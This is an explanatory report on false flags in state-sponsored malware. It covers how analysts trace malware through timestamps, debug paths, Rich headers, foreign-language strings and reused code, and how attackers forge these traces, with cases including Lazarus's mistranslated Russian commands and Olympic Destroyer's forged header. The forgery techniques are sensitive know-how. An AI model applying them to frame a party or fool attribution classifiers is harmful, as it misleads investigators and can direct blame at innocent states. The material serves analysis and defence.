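# False flags in state malware: how planted artefacts frame another country, and what attribution classifiers should do about it

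## How malware is traced to a state, and what a false flag is

Malware is software designed to spy on, damage or take control of other people's computers. Criminals write most of it, for money. Intelligence services and armed forces also write it, or hire people who do, and use it to steal documents, follow dissidents or destroy an opponent's data. They rarely admit this, so others have to judge which group, organisation or state made or used a piece of malware. This is called attribution. Security companies and intelligence agencies attribute malware from traces in the code, in the files around it and on the servers that control it. Researchers have also trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to do part of the job.

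A false flag is a deliberate attempt to have an operation attributed to someone else. The term comes from naval warfare, in which ships hoisted another nation's flag to confuse an enemy or shift the blame. According to The Cipher Brief, a security and intelligence news site, crews sometimes wore the other nation's emblems too. In malware, the false flag may be a few words of a foreign language, a function copied from another group's program or a false date. Analysts normally rely on such small details to trace malware, so planted ones can mislead them.

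### What survives in a program

A programmer writes source code, which is text in a language such as C++. A compiler translates each source file into machine code, and a linker joins the results with ready-made library code into one file that Windows can run, in a format called Portable Executable. This process removes the programmer's comments and most variable names, but it also adds material that the programmer never typed. An analyst who takes the file apart finds this material along with what remains of the programmer's own text.

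The linker, for instance, stamps the file with the date and time of the build. One stamp is weak evidence because anyone can change it, but a large set of related samples is more useful. Two Kaspersky researchers, Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade (2016), describe in *Wave your false flags!*, their survey of deception, how analysts line up the stamps, look for the peaks and troughs of an office day and infer a time zone. A time zone alone does not identify a country, since a working day nine hours ahead of Greenwich fits Pyongyang, Seoul and Tokyo equally well.

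Many programs carry another date in their debug record, as Microsoft's *IMAGE_DEBUG_DIRECTORY structure (winnt.h)* documents, so an author who alters only one date leaves a discrepancy. The linker writes a companion file for finding bugs and, as LLVM's *The PDB Info Stream (aka the PDB Stream)* explains, puts the information a debugger needs to match the two in the program's debug record. This often includes the companion file's full folder path on the developer's machine. Analysts value these debug paths because they may contain a user name or the internal name of a project.

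Strings, the readable text stored inside a program, can give away the author's language, and clumsy English suggests a non-native speaker. Icons, menus and other resources carry a language code that may reflect the settings of the developer's computer. The names that operators choose on the victim's machine can also hint at their language. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2026) relays a report from the security company ESET that Sandworm, a group that Western governments place inside Russian military intelligence, launched two data-wiping programs against a Ukrainian university in April 2025. The group started one of them through a scheduled task named DavaniGulyashaSdeshka, slang for something like "eat some goulash". Whoever chose the name knew colloquial Russian or copied it from someone who did, which could be true of many people in many countries, including Ukraine.

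The Rich header is a more obscure clue. It is an undocumented block that the linker in Microsoft's Visual Studio has added to every native Windows program it builds since a 1990s release (Poslušný and Kálnai, 2020, *Rich Headers*). It lists the tools used in the build, with a product identifier, a build number and a count of uses for each, and developers cannot opt out. Two samples with the same unusual list may well come from the same developers, and *Finding the Needle*, a study of 964,816 malware samples, showed how analysts can use the header to sort them. Forgers noticed the header too. Whoever wrote Olympic Destroyer, the worm that struck the 2018 Winter Olympics, planted a false clue in a metadata field that nobody had used for attribution before, according to ICRC's *Know your enemy and know yourself* (2019). *Some Malicious PE Stats* (Mertens, 2026) advises analysts never to trust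 what they see in such metadata.

### What connects one sample to another

Some traces are useful mainly when they recur across several files. Programmers reuse code that has worked, so when a group abandons an exposed toolkit and writes a new one, the new one tends to contain functions from the old. Shared passwords and encryption keys can also link files. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade describe a case in which researchers tied seemingly unrelated malware families to a single actor because their installers all protected the payload with the same hard-coded password. A long random key that appears twice is unlikely to be a coincidence, but someone may have copied it.

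An exploit, the code that uses a software flaw to gain access, can also link two campaigns. Two people who discover the same flaw will usually write different code for it, so identical code in both campaigns suggests one author or a shared supplier, who may have sold it to two separate groups.

Investigators also look at the command-and-control servers that send malware its instructions. These take money and effort to set up, so groups reuse them, and Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade call this reuse often the most telling sign that a known attacker is back. Kaspersky's *'Unpacking' technical attribution and challenges for ensuring stability in cyberspace* mentions habits that also help, such as the resellers a group favours, the way it configures its machines, and the fixed order in which its operators gather information from each newly compromised computer. Occasionally an operator forgets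 to use an anonymising service and connects from an address that reveals their region. Otherwise an address is poor evidence of nationality, because North Korean hackers work from China and India, and intruders from every country route their attacks through hacked machines elsewhere.

The choice of victims is also evidence of who is behind an attack. An intruder who spends months inside a foreign ministry's network is presumably after diplomatic information. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade consider this evidence harder to fake than most indicators, because it involves real conflicts that the public can see. They also concede that conclusions drawn from it are largely interpretation. Several states may want the same ministry's documents, and an analyst who already suspects one of them can easily find a motive for it.

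### Samples, groups and states

An analyst can use these traces to ask which samples belong together, which group made or used them, and which state, if any, is behind the group. Newspapers tend to treat these as one question.

Shared code, keys and servers still help analysts a lot in sorting malware samples, but less than they used to. Kaspersky observes that some attackers have replaced homemade tools with open-source ones, which anybody can download, and that separate teams with the same sponsor share tools. A prominent victim may also have several intruders in its network at once, and the analyst then has to guess which files belong to which intruder.

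When analysts attribute malware samples to a named group such as APT41 (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat"), they link the samples to a consistent pattern of intrusions, not to identified people. Each company defines these patterns from the attacks it sees, so one vendor's groups often don't match another's (Sophos, 2025). Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* (2026) describes groups giving other groups access to networks they have already broken into. Such a network then contains traces of both groups, although nobody meant to frame anyone.

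Linking a group to a state is harder still, because no string in a file shows who its author works for. Russian intelligence agencies work with criminals, activists and private hackers, and The Cipher Brief argues that clues common among Russian actors could come from any of these, with or without the government's support, or from foreigners posing as Russians. Skill is also an unreliable guide. *Honing Cyber Attribution* points out that a state can hand an operation to outsiders, so an unsophisticated attack may still have a government behind it. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Herbert Lin distinguishes between the machine an attack came from, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible, and holds that every such judgement involves some uncertainty.

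Uncertainty grows with each step of an attribution. If an analyst is 90 per cent sure that a sample belongs to a cluster, 90 per cent sure of the group given the cluster, and 90 per cent sure of the state given both, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent.

However, analysts seldom rebuild the whole chain each time. According to ICRC, most successful attributions have linked a new attack to a known one, and analysts then apply the old verdict to the new sample. A forger can therefore frame a country with less work, by getting a sample filed under a group already tied to that country. Honest errors spread the same way. Kaspersky warns that crediting one tool to the wrong group can corrupt the industry's shared knowledge for years, and TrendAI, a Trend Micro business unit, cautions against relying on whatever name another vendor already uses. Group names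 increasingly identify the state as well, so repeating a name also repeats the accusation. In Google's current scheme, a name containing CASTLE means China, ION Iran, NEPTUNE North Korea and RELIC Russia.

### Evidence that governments keep to themselves

Private analysts can rarely trace the payment for a server, and are even less likely to be able to read a suspect's messages. Governments can sometimes do both, which gives them evidence that malware analysis cannot provide. In 2010, the US National Security Agency reportedly broke into the Chinese networks that connect North Korea to the internet. According to The Cipher Brief, this is probably why Washington blamed Pyongyang so quickly for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Dutch intelligence reportedly entered the network of a Moscow university where Russian hackers worked, and watched through the security cameras who came and went.

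Outsiders rarely see the secret intelligence behind an attribution. *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, covers Russian interference in the 2016 election. It states that its conclusions match those of the classified version but that it omits the full supporting information. Kaspersky describes a partial solution called "parallel construction", in which analysts who have learned the answer in secret then assemble technical evidence that they can show. If they cannot do this, they have to make the accusation without public proof or not make it.

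Robert Dannenberg, a former CIA division chief, told The Cipher Brief that false flags generally do not fool intelligence services for long and serve mainly to confuse the public. He may be right, but the services know only about the false flags they detected, and outsiders cannot check their evidence. Companies and classifiers have to rely on technical traces, which a forger can fake.

### What counts as a false flag

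A trace is a false flag only if someone planted it on purpose and it points to somebody in particular. A trace that fails either condition can look the same in the file.

An intruder who strips the dates and file paths out of a program, or connects through an anonymising network, is hiding. This leaves the analyst with less evidence, so the analyst should answer "unknown".

Shared tools can mislead investigators even when the attackers don't intend to frame anyone. The attackers of the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012 and of Sony Pictures in 2014 both used a disk-wiping tool called RawDisk, yet investigators mostly attribute the Aramco attack to Iran and the Sony attack to North Korea. It is also hard to infer intent from a file, because a borrowed function would look the same whether it was copied to imitate another group or to save time. WikiLeaks suggested, from files it presented as the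 CIA's, that a unit named Umbrage collected other people's hacking tools in order to imitate them. The Cipher Brief considers it more likely that the unit wanted to save time.

It is harder to say whether posing as hacktivists (politically motivated hackers) counts as a false flag. Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, says that in a false flag the attacker "pretends to be another actor who actually exists". He excludes merely inventing an online identity, because a victim who retaliates will hit whoever the attacker pretended to be. Yet in an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), he counts a fake hacktivist profile that claims a link to the Islamic State among the methods. The two statements are consistent if the test is whether a real party gets the blame. The "Guardians of Peace", who claimed the Sony attack, had no visible existence before or after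 it, and the name framed nobody. The "Cyber Caliphate", which claimed the 2015 attack on the French broadcaster TV5Monde, was just as new, but it was a false flag because it spoke for the Islamic State, while investigators came to suspect APT28, a group with links to Russian military intelligence.

Some misleading clues are noise and don't point to any one country. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade believe Cloud Atlas is an Eastern European group, probably Russian-speaking, but its phone malware contained Arabic strings in one version, Hindi characters in another, and the phrase "God_Save_The_Queen". They allow that the developers may simply have borrowed code from many places. If the developers left these clues on purpose, the aim was probably to make every language clue worthless, not to have Britain blamed. Noise ought to push a classifier towards abstention, a refusal to name any group,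 whereas a false flag pushes it towards one particular wrong name.

### How analysts grade their confidence

Analysts usually attach a confidence level to an attribution. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adapts a scale published by ODNI. High confidence requires consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources, few gaps and assumptions, some consideration of alternatives, and a low potential for deception, though Sophos acknowledges that such judgements might still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but lacks the quality or corroboration needed for high confidence. The Center for Internet Security's *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques* describes low confidence as based on sources too scant, questionable or fragmented to support solid inferences.

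Confidence in this sense is separate from probability. An analyst can call a group's guilt "very likely" with low confidence, because the few reports available agree but are poor. A classifier's score of 0.97 for a group reflects how well the sample fits what the classifier learned about that group. It is neither the probability that the group is guilty nor a measure of confidence in the evidence, and it doesn't account for whether the resemblance was faked.

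Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, set out a fuller procedure in 2025, and Wilhoit and Falcone presented it at a conference that September in *From clusters to actors*. The team starts with an activity cluster, normally at least two related events, such as two banks receiving the same malicious file. It usually watches a cluster for at least six months before promoting it to a temporary threat group, which means the team believes a single actor is responsible but doesn't know who that actor works for. A permanent name requires high confidence, several reliable sources, and multiple pieces of evidence on each of the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims. A review board checks the findings.

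Each item of evidence gets two scores under the Admiralty System, a grading scheme for intelligence reports. A letter from A to F rates the reliability of the source, and a number from 1 (confirmed) to 6 (impossible to judge) rates the credibility of the information. Data from the team's own sensors start at A. An IP address starts at 4, "doubtfully true", because addresses change hands quickly, but an analyst may give it a better score if, for example, it appears in the malware's configuration and the malware is actively using it.

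Unit 42's analysts check for deception by asking whether the choice of victims looks designed to implicate another actor, and they expect long observation to filter out short-lived false flags. Their reliability and credibility scores are less useful for detecting deception. A planted string on a victim's disk can earn an A for reliability because the team's sensors recorded it. It can also earn a 2 for credibility, "probably true", because that score only requires information to be logical and consistent with whatever else is known on the subject, and a competent forger will have made sure the string meets both conditions.

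## Case reports of planted foreign-language text

Foreign words are among the easiest false clues to plant, because a programmer can change most strings without affecting what the program does. They are also fairly easy to check, since a native speaker can often tell when a non-native speaker wrote them. Security companies have described several suspected cases since 2014, some with much stronger evidence than others.

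### Cloud Atlas and Wild Neutron

In December 2014 the American security company Blue Coat exposed a spying campaign aimed mainly at Russian and other Eastern European targets in diplomacy, energy and finance. Blue Coat called the campaign Inception, and Kaspersky called the group behind it Cloud Atlas. The campaign's phone malware contained different language clues for each type of phone. According to Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, the BlackBerry version had Arabic strings and "God_Save_The_Queen", the Android version had Hindi characters, and the iPhone version had the name "JohnClerk" in a project path.

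PNF Software's *Red October Malware for Android* (2014) mentions only four strings, partly in Hindi, in an Android program that posed as a WhatsApp update. The strings could easily have come from copied code.

Other odd clues had ordinary explanations. One of the group's bait documents had a Spanish title and came from a Spanish speaker's computer, probably because the attackers had stolen it from an adviser at the Spanish embassy in Moscow. Many of the group's connections came from South Korea, but mostly through hacked home routers. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade place the group in Eastern Europe because its targets, bait documents and compression code closely matched those of Red October, an earlier campaign against Russia. They judged that the language clues were meant to confuse only after weighing them against this other evidence, and after the group had served some researchers an unrelated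 program that looked Chinese.

Blue Coat was more confident that the confusion was intentional. Its researcher Waylon Grange described deliberate "red herrings" in Dark Reading's *'Inception' Cyber Espionage Campaign Targets PCs, Smartphones*. Grange also noted that the attackers mostly worked from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Eastern European time, but conceded that this might be a ploy too. An analyst who believes that a group plants clues also has to doubt the clues that support their preferred answer.

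Wild Neutron, which broke into Apple, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter, is even harder to judge. Its Windows malware contained the Romanian "la revedere" (goodbye) and the Russian "uspeshno" (successfully), the latter in Latin letters. Both are correct, so there are no language errors to use as clues. One author could know both languages, as many people in Moldova do, but that is hardly evidence that the author was Moldovan.

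Wild Neutron's choice of victims didn't settle the matter either. It targeted law firms, investment firms, Bitcoin companies, businesses involved in mergers and a jihadist web forum, but apparently no government or diplomatic institutions. Researchers concluded that it was probably a mercenary group working for several clients. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade class the two words as misleading, but they don't know who wrote the malware, and without knowing that, nobody can tell whether either word was genuine.

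### Names inside Duqu 2.0

In 2015 Kaspersky found Duqu 2.0, a successor to the 2011 spyware Duqu, inside its own network. One component was a network driver that the operators could switch on by sending it a packet containing a particular phrase. The phrase was "romanian.antihacker" in the 32-bit version and "ugly.gorilla" in the 64-bit version.

Ugly Gorilla was the nickname of Wang Dong, one of five Chinese army officers whom a US grand jury indicted in 2014 for hacking. Wang belonged to the group APT1, also called Comment Crew. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade nevertheless call the idea that this group wrote Duqu 2.0 "patently ridiculous". Parts of the program were so similar to the original Duqu that APT1 would have needed the original's source code, and the other indicators pointed elsewhere.

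The switching phrase could have been anything, including a random number, so somebody chose the name on purpose, but their reason is less certain. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade think the developers saw the driver as the part investigators were most likely to find, because the other modules ran only in memory. They suggest that a hurried response team might then have searched the web for the phrase, read about the indictment and blamed China, though they say only that this "may" have worked. The developers could also have chosen the phrase as a private joke. The string is probably not evidence either way about APT1's involvement.

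### The Russian commands in the Lazarus bank malware

The best-documented case concerns Lazarus, the group that investigators link to North Korea and to the attack on Sony Pictures. According to BAE Systems' *Lazarus & Watering-hole Attacks* (2017), the website badcyber.com reported in early February 2017 that malware had hit more than 20 commercial banks in Poland. The attackers had tampered with the website of Poland's financial regulator, and bank staff picked up the malware by visiting it. Later that month, *Lazarus' False Flag Malware*, by BAE's analysts Shevchenko and Nish, described half a dozen samples that used Russian words as commands and to mark the state of their connection to the command-and-control server.

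Russians were believable suspects because several Russian criminal gangs specialise in attacking banks, as Computerworld pointed out at the time. But the Russian words were written in Latin letters, and most of them were wrong. *Experts at BAE Systems found false flags in the Lazarus malware* (Paganini, 2017) reproduces BAE's list of the words. The table below repeats that list and adds a last column on how a Russian reader would understand each word as written.

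| Word in the malware | What the malware used it for | BAE's corrected form | Meaning as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| nachalo | start a session | (no error) | "beginning" |
| ustanavlivat | set up the connection | ustanovit' | not a Russian word |
| poluchit | receive data | poluchit' | "he will receive" |
| pereslat | send data | pereslat' | not a Russian word |
| derzhat | keep the session open | derzhat' | "they hold" |
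| vykhodit | end the session | vyiti | "he goes out" |

Most Russian infinitives end in a *t* followed by the soft sign (ь), a silent letter that changes the consonant before it. Transliteration usually shows it as an apostrophe. The malware's author left it off all five verbs, which turned three of them into other forms of the same verb and the other two into forms that don't exist. This alone is weak evidence, because Russians who type their language in Latin letters often drop the soft sign too.

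The choice of verbs is stronger evidence that the author was not a native speaker. Russian verbs generally come in pairs, one for an action in progress or repeated, the other for an action completed once. "Ustanavlivat'" means to be establishing something, and "vykhodit'" to be exiting. Opening or closing a connection is a single completed action, so a native speaker would choose the other verb in each pair. Someone who typed a single English word into a translation website, without context, could easily get the wrong verb. BAE thought that five of the six words had probably come from an online translator.

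Trend Micro's independent analysis of the same campaign, *RATANKBA*, objects that infinitives make awkward commands. This is not very convincing, because the Russian edition of Windows labels its menu commands with infinitives, and the form Trend Micro prefers, "ustanovit", is an infinitive too. Its other example is much better. One sample contained the name "klyent2podklychit", roughly "client2connect". The "2" stands for "to" because the two words sound alike in English, but the Russian for "two" is "dva", so the pun doesn't work in Russian. Whoever wrote the name apparently translated an English phrase piece by piece. Trend Micro adds that Russian programmers normally write "connect" in English anyway.

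Group-IB's *Lazarus Arisen* also describes a command named "poluchit", Russian for "to receive", that made the malware send a network address to its server. Group-IB treats this as a contradiction, though it may be less of one than it looks, because the operator did receive the address and an English-speaking programmer might well have called the command "get". Either way, the word looks like a translation. Group-IB found that the remote-control program in the same toolkit used ordinary English abbreviations for its commands. The Russian appeared in a new version of a different module, after Lazarus's 2016 robbery of Bangladesh's central bank had attracted attention.

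Group-IB counts two more Russian clues as part of the disguise. The attackers protected their files with Enigma Protector, a commercial product by a Russian developer, and took exploits from kits made by Russian-speaking criminals. Neither is good evidence of a false flag, because both had practical uses and were available to anyone with money or the right contacts. Eight years later another security company found Enigma Protector on malware from a Chinese group and treated it only as a way to hinder analysis.

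The bad Russian is stronger evidence that the malware's authors were not native speakers than that they planted a false flag. In a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2017), BAE's analysts wrote that it "strongly implies" non-native authors, and that the words therefore appeared to be a false flag. Trend Micro was only "inclined to surmise" a false flag. Being foreign doesn't prove that the authors meant to deceive, but there is a good separate argument that they did. The commands pass between the program and its operators, so no victim would read them, and a North Korean programmer had no practical reason to translate them into Russian.

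The bad Russian does not identify North Korea, because almost anyone outside the Russian-speaking world could have written it. Analysts had to use other evidence to identify Lazarus. According to Kaspersky Lab's *Lazarus Under the Hood*, Symantec had noticed reused strings in the malware at a Polish customer and had seen a Lazarus wiping tool in Poland, but Kaspersky Lab did not consider this conclusive. Group-IB traced the attackers through three layers of hacked servers to two IP addresses. One belonged to a North Korean provider, and the other was in a block of a Chinese company's addresses that some sources say North Korea uses. IP addresses are generally poor evidence, as the previous section explained, but these carry more weight because the attackers had used the chain of servers to hide them. Group-IB acknowledges that the disguise misled some researchers who had made only a quick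 analysis.

Later Lazarus campaigns contained foreign text that was harder to interpret. Recorded Future's *North Korea Targeted South Korean Cryptocurrency Users and Exchange* describes code from late 2017 whose function names were Chinese words in Latin letters. "Yima" (decode) and "yaoshi" (key) matched what their functions did, but "yinzi" (factor, or money) did not. The company suggested that the names might be a false flag, that the exploit might have come from a Chinese supplier, or that the developer might have known some Chinese.

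Ransomware used in a theft at a Taiwanese bank the same year contained a list of three system languages, Russian, Ukrainian and Belarusian. It shut itself down if it found Ukrainian or Belarusian, but never checked for Russian. Criminals in the region often spare computers in their own countries this way, so the list looked like their work. BAE's analysts, quoted by Security Affairs, wrote that they did not know whether the list was a false flag.

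Attackers can also write bad Russian without trying to frame anyone. In 2020, to persuade an intended victim to enable a dangerous feature of Microsoft Office, Lazarus sent them emails in Russian because that was a language they read. Kaspersky found no mistakes in the messages of 21 to 26 May but numerous mistakes in later ones.

### Farsi in Israel

Mandiant's *UNC215* (2021) describes a group of that name, which Mandiant attributes to China. From January 2019 the group broke into Israeli government bodies, IT providers and telecommunications companies. Its signature malware, FOCUSFJORD, keeps its settings in the Windows registry, a database of system settings, under names fixed in its code. Those names were in Farsi, the main language of Iran, in samples from Israeli and Emirati networks and in one that probably came from a financial organisation in Uzbekistan. Linguists judged that an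 automatic translator had produced the names, because native speakers rarely use those terms.

Two other clues pointed to Iran. A Turkish-language document, apparently bait for a Turkish government body, contained file paths beginning "C:\Users\Iran", and on at least three occasions the group used an Iranian tool whose source code had leaked. However, another sample from Uzbekistan had Hindi registry names and an Arabic error message. That combination points to no single country and looks more like the noise in Cloud Atlas.

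Mandiant states in its introduction that the group employed false flags, but in the detailed discussion it writes only that the Iranian clues "may have been intended" to mislead. News coverage kept the stronger version, as in The Record's *Chinese cyber spies targeted Israel posing as Iranian hackers*. The cautious wording seems right for the registry names. Mandiant's list of suspected FOCUSFJORD targets includes Iran, so the developers may have chosen Farsi names to blend in on Iranian computers and then reused the samples elsewhere. A user folder called "Iran" in a Turkish document is harder to explain innocently.

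The disguise was unlikely to fool an investigator who saw more than one victim, because UNC215 used identical files against several organisations and reused servers and security certificates. But Iran is an obvious enemy of Israel, and VOA (2021) reports that the initial evidence pointed investigators to Iran before they looked more closely.

### Cyrillic letters in a campaign against Chinese speakers

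In December 2025 the security company ReliaQuest reported a fake Microsoft Teams website aimed at Chinese speakers. The download was named "MSTчamsSetup.zip", with the Cyrillic letter ч in place of the *e* in "Teams". A program inside it displayed Russian text. ReliaQuest's *Silver Fox's Russian Ruse* attributes the campaign to Silver Fox, a Chinese group, with high confidence, and describes the Russian elements as a "likely" attempt to mislead.

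BAE's grammatical method doesn't help here because the program with the Russian text was an altered copy of a Microsoft installer, and Microsoft presumably wrote the Russian. The letter ч is an odd replacement for the *e* in "Teams", since it represents a "ch" sound and looks nothing like an *e*. Cyrillic has a letter identical to the Latin *e* that would have gone unnoticed, so the author either wanted people to see the ч or didn't care if they did. The ч could also have helped the file get past software that searches file names for "Teams".

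ReliaQuest relied on other evidence to attribute the campaign to Silver Fox. The malware, ValleyRAT, checked for an antivirus product popular in China. The researchers searched for copies of the website's background image and found 20 related domains that had hosted fake Telegram pages in March 2025, in line with an earlier Silver Fox campaign. They also found 18 more servers at a hosting company the group had used before.

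ReliaQuest then compared three suspects (Silver Fox, a Russian ransomware criminal and a Russian state group) against seven pieces of evidence. It used analysis of competing hypotheses, which favours the suspect with the least evidence against it. Silver Fox had one weak contradiction, the use of false flags, which ReliaQuest regarded as more typical of Russian state groups. The Russian criminal had three strong contradictions and a weak one, and the Russian state group had four strong ones. The comparison makes a Russian culprit very unlikely, but it does less to rule out another Chinese-speaking gang, because ReliaQuest didn't include one.

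Later that month, Ashmore and Glue of the security company NCC Group reported in *Black Hole of Trust* that they had found a control panel the operators had left open to the internet. The panel was in Chinese, recorded times in China Standard Time and counted clicks on the fake download links, including 217 from mainland China in one week. The researchers also found "SignчlSetup.exe" and "SiGuчTalk.zip", in which the same letter replaces an *a*. They take these names as support for the false-flag reading, but other samples they attribute to the same group contained no Cyrillic. A group that seriously wanted to pass for Russian would presumably have used Cyrillic more consistently.

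It is also unclear whether a state was involved. ReliaQuest describes Silver Fox as a state-sponsored group that also steals money, but Ashmore and Glue note that analysts in China track it as a criminal group. Criminals who rob people in their own country have their own reasons to look foreign, such as avoiding the police.

### The CIA's Marble files

All these cases start with malware found on a victim's computer, but the Marble files are leaked source code. On 31 March 2017 WikiLeaks published the 676 files and presented them as a CIA tool for hiding text in malware. FCW's *WikiLeaks exposes more alleged CIA cyber tools* (2017) reports that the CIA would not authenticate the release.

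Marble scrambles the strings in a program so that an analyst who opens the file sees no readable words, and the program unscrambles them when it runs. A distinctive scrambling method can itself identify a developer, according to the documentation quoted in WikiLeaks' *Vault 7* (2017), so Marble offers several methods and can pick one at random. The files also include a tool for reversing the process. The dispute is about the test examples, which are in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Arabic and Farsi as well as English.

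WikiLeaks inferred that the CIA could use Marble for a "double game". The agency could, for example, put Chinese text into a program and hide it badly, so that an investigator who found it would trust it more because someone had apparently tried to conceal it. This would explain why a tool for hiding text might also be used to plant it. iTnews' *WikiLeaks dumps CIA malware obfuscation code* likewise describes a component called Warble as able to add foreign-language text to malware.

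Jake Williams, founder of the security firm Rendition Infosec, spent half an hour on the code and disagreed "emphatically". In Softpedia's *The code obfuscating tool is used to confuse researchers* (2017), he says the Chinese and Russian examples show only that the developers tested the tool with Unicode, the standard for encoding the world's scripts. That test makes sense, because a scrambler that works on English letters may garble characters that take up more space. A spy agency also needs foreign text for other purposes, such as the fake error messages that WikiLeaks itself mentions, which would have to be in the victim's language.

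The poor quality of the foreign text also counts against the double game WikiLeaks described. CyberScoop's *WikiLeaks is probably exaggerating what’s in its latest CIA leak* reports that the strings were close to gibberish. Under WikiLeaks' theory, the deception works when investigators uncover and read the hidden words, and gibberish would fail at that point. Another researcher, Jonathan Nichols, told CyberScoop that Marble's scrambling follows a pattern analysts could recognise, and that it would be safer to hire programmers who speak the language.

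Williams's explanation fits these files better. They don't rule out that the CIA plants foreign text, and somebody could have replaced the test strings with good Chinese. But in its release, WikiLeaks named no operation in which the agency had used Marble this way. It had made a similar accusation about the CIA's Umbrage unit earlier that month, which The Intercept (2017) also disputed.

### Borrowed, accidental or planted text

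A foreign word in a program may have come with borrowed code, been left by accident or been planted, and analysts can rarely tell which from the word alone. They have argued most persuasively for planting when the text served no purpose for the attackers and there was separate evidence of who the attackers were. The Lazarus commands meet both conditions. Duqu 2.0's "ugly.gorilla" comes close, although the evidence rules out APT1 more clearly than it shows what the developers intended. Wild Neutron's two words remain unexplained because there is no separate evidence about the author.

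A writer who makes grammatical mistakes is probably not a native speaker, but may be a native speaker pretending not to be. Good grammar is weak evidence of the writer's origin, because an agency can employ native speakers, and a forgery of that quality may never appear in a published report. Translation software has improved a great deal since 2017, which makes mistakes like those in the Lazarus malware easier to avoid.

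A simple classifier also ignores grammar. CyberScoop said that Marble's foreign strings might fool an automated program such as an antivirus system, but not a person who looked closely. The Russian words in the Lazarus malware would probably have had the same effect. They made a Russian author seem less likely to a Russian speaker, but a classifier that had learned to associate Russian words with Russian groups would have counted each one as evidence of a Russian author.

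## Olympic Destroyer, a case of copied code and a forged file header

Olympic Destroyer, the worm that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, contained false clues in its code and file metadata. Checking these takes a specialist, whereas any Russian speaker could see that something was wrong with Lazarus's commands. One of the false clues produced a perfect match with Lazarus in a security company's software.

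### The attack on the opening ceremony

The Games opened in Pyeongchang on the evening of 9 February 2018. The official website went down, so many spectators could not print their tickets, and the Wi-Fi failed for reporters. The gates and lifts at a nearby ski resort hotel stopped working.

Cisco's threat research team, Talos, described the malware three days later. The main program stole passwords from web browsers and Windows and wrote them into a new copy of itself. It used the passwords to log in to neighbouring computers and started the copy there with PsExec, a legitimate Microsoft administration tool. Meanwhile a separate component, the wiper, overwrote files on shared network drives for an hour. The malware also deleted backups and event logs, disabled the Windows services and shut the computer down.

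Each copy of the worm carried the passwords and computer names that earlier copies had collected, with new entries at the end. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* explains how analysts used these lists to trace the worm back to at least three starting points: the IT company Atos, the ski resort hotels and the server of the Games' website. The lists could mislead, because some researchers had run the worm on test machines and uploaded the new copies to VirusTotal, a public file-scanning service. Those copies contained passwords from the researchers' own computers.

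### Clues pointing to North Korea, China and Russia

Companies began linking the worm to particular countries within days, mostly because of small overlaps with older malware.

One of several overlaps that pointed to North Korea was a file name. The worm checked for a file named evtchk.txt, and BlueNoroff, the Lazarus offshoot that robs banks, had used files named evtdiag.exe, evtsys.exe and evtchk.bat in the Bangladesh theft. Cisco Talos calls this a weak clue, since similar file names are easy to choose by accident and even easier to copy.

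The wiper was a better match. It overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes of a large file, which ruins the file and saves time. BlueNoroff's wiper used the same rule, and Cisco Talos knew of no other malware that did. Kaspersky noted that BlueNoroff's version also renames and deletes each file, and rated the similarity a weak link at most. BAE Systems had published the file names and the wiping function in 2016, so anyone could have imitated them. The function was an obvious choice for a forger because, according to Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), BAE had used it to connect the Bangladesh malware to other North Korean tools.

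The worm also seemed to share Lazarus's habit of protecting payloads with passwords. Some Lazarus malware keeps its payload encrypted until an operator supplies a password, so an analyst who finds the file cannot read it. Lazarus chose passwords of more than 30 characters and never stored them in the malware. Olympic Destroyer protected its modules with the password "123". Because it spread without an operator to type the password, the password had to be stored inside the worm, which made the protection useless. Kaspersky thought Lazarus unlikely to do this. The mismatch counts against Lazarus, but a careless programmer could have chosen "123" without trying to imitate Lazarus.

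Intezer, an Israeli company that specialises in recognising reused code, found the clues that pointed to China. It found that Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5 per cent of its code with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a Chinese group. It also found fragments that it associated with two other Chinese groups, APT10 and APT12, and told the trade news site SecurityWeek that the fragments were "uniquely linked" to the three groups.

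Olympic Destroyer's password stealer shares code with the APT3 tool because both were based on Mimikatz, an open-source program for extracting passwords from Windows. The 18.5 per cent figure is correct, but it measures how much code two programs share, not how many other programs contain the same code. Shared code is strong evidence of a common author only if it is rare.

The APT10 overlap is harder to dismiss. It concerned a function that generates keys for AES, a standard encryption method, and Intezer had seen this function only in APT10's malware. Cisco Talos wondered whether the malware's author had given away a vital clue. Eight months later, *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer* (Rascagnères and Mercer, 2018), a conference paper by two Talos researchers, repeated the point and still offered no explanation for the overlap. The function may have come from code that Intezer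 had never collected, in which case it only looked unique to APT10.

The clues pointing to Russia involved NotPetya, destructive malware that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017. Britain publicly blamed it on Russian military intelligence, the GRU, in the same month as the Olympics. NotPetya had spread partly with EternalBlue and EternalRomance, two exploits that leaked from the US National Security Agency. Olympic Destroyer used neither, but it loaded four data structures that also appear in public demonstration code for EternalBlue, and never used them. Cisco Talos thought the malware's author had probably left them as a trap for analysts, but allowed that they could be the remains of an abandoned feature. Microsoft's security team announced that Olympic Destroyer used EternalRomance, then withdrew the claim a couple of days later. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated False Flags Planted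 in Olympic Destroyer Malware* still repeated it as fact in March.

Olympic Destroyer and NotPetya also spread by misusing the same legitimate Windows tools, and both passed stolen passwords between their components through a named pipe, a channel that lets one program send data to another. Both cleared event logs and deleted backups, but Kaspersky found that the code for this differed and that security blogs had already discussed the commands, so this similarity proved little.

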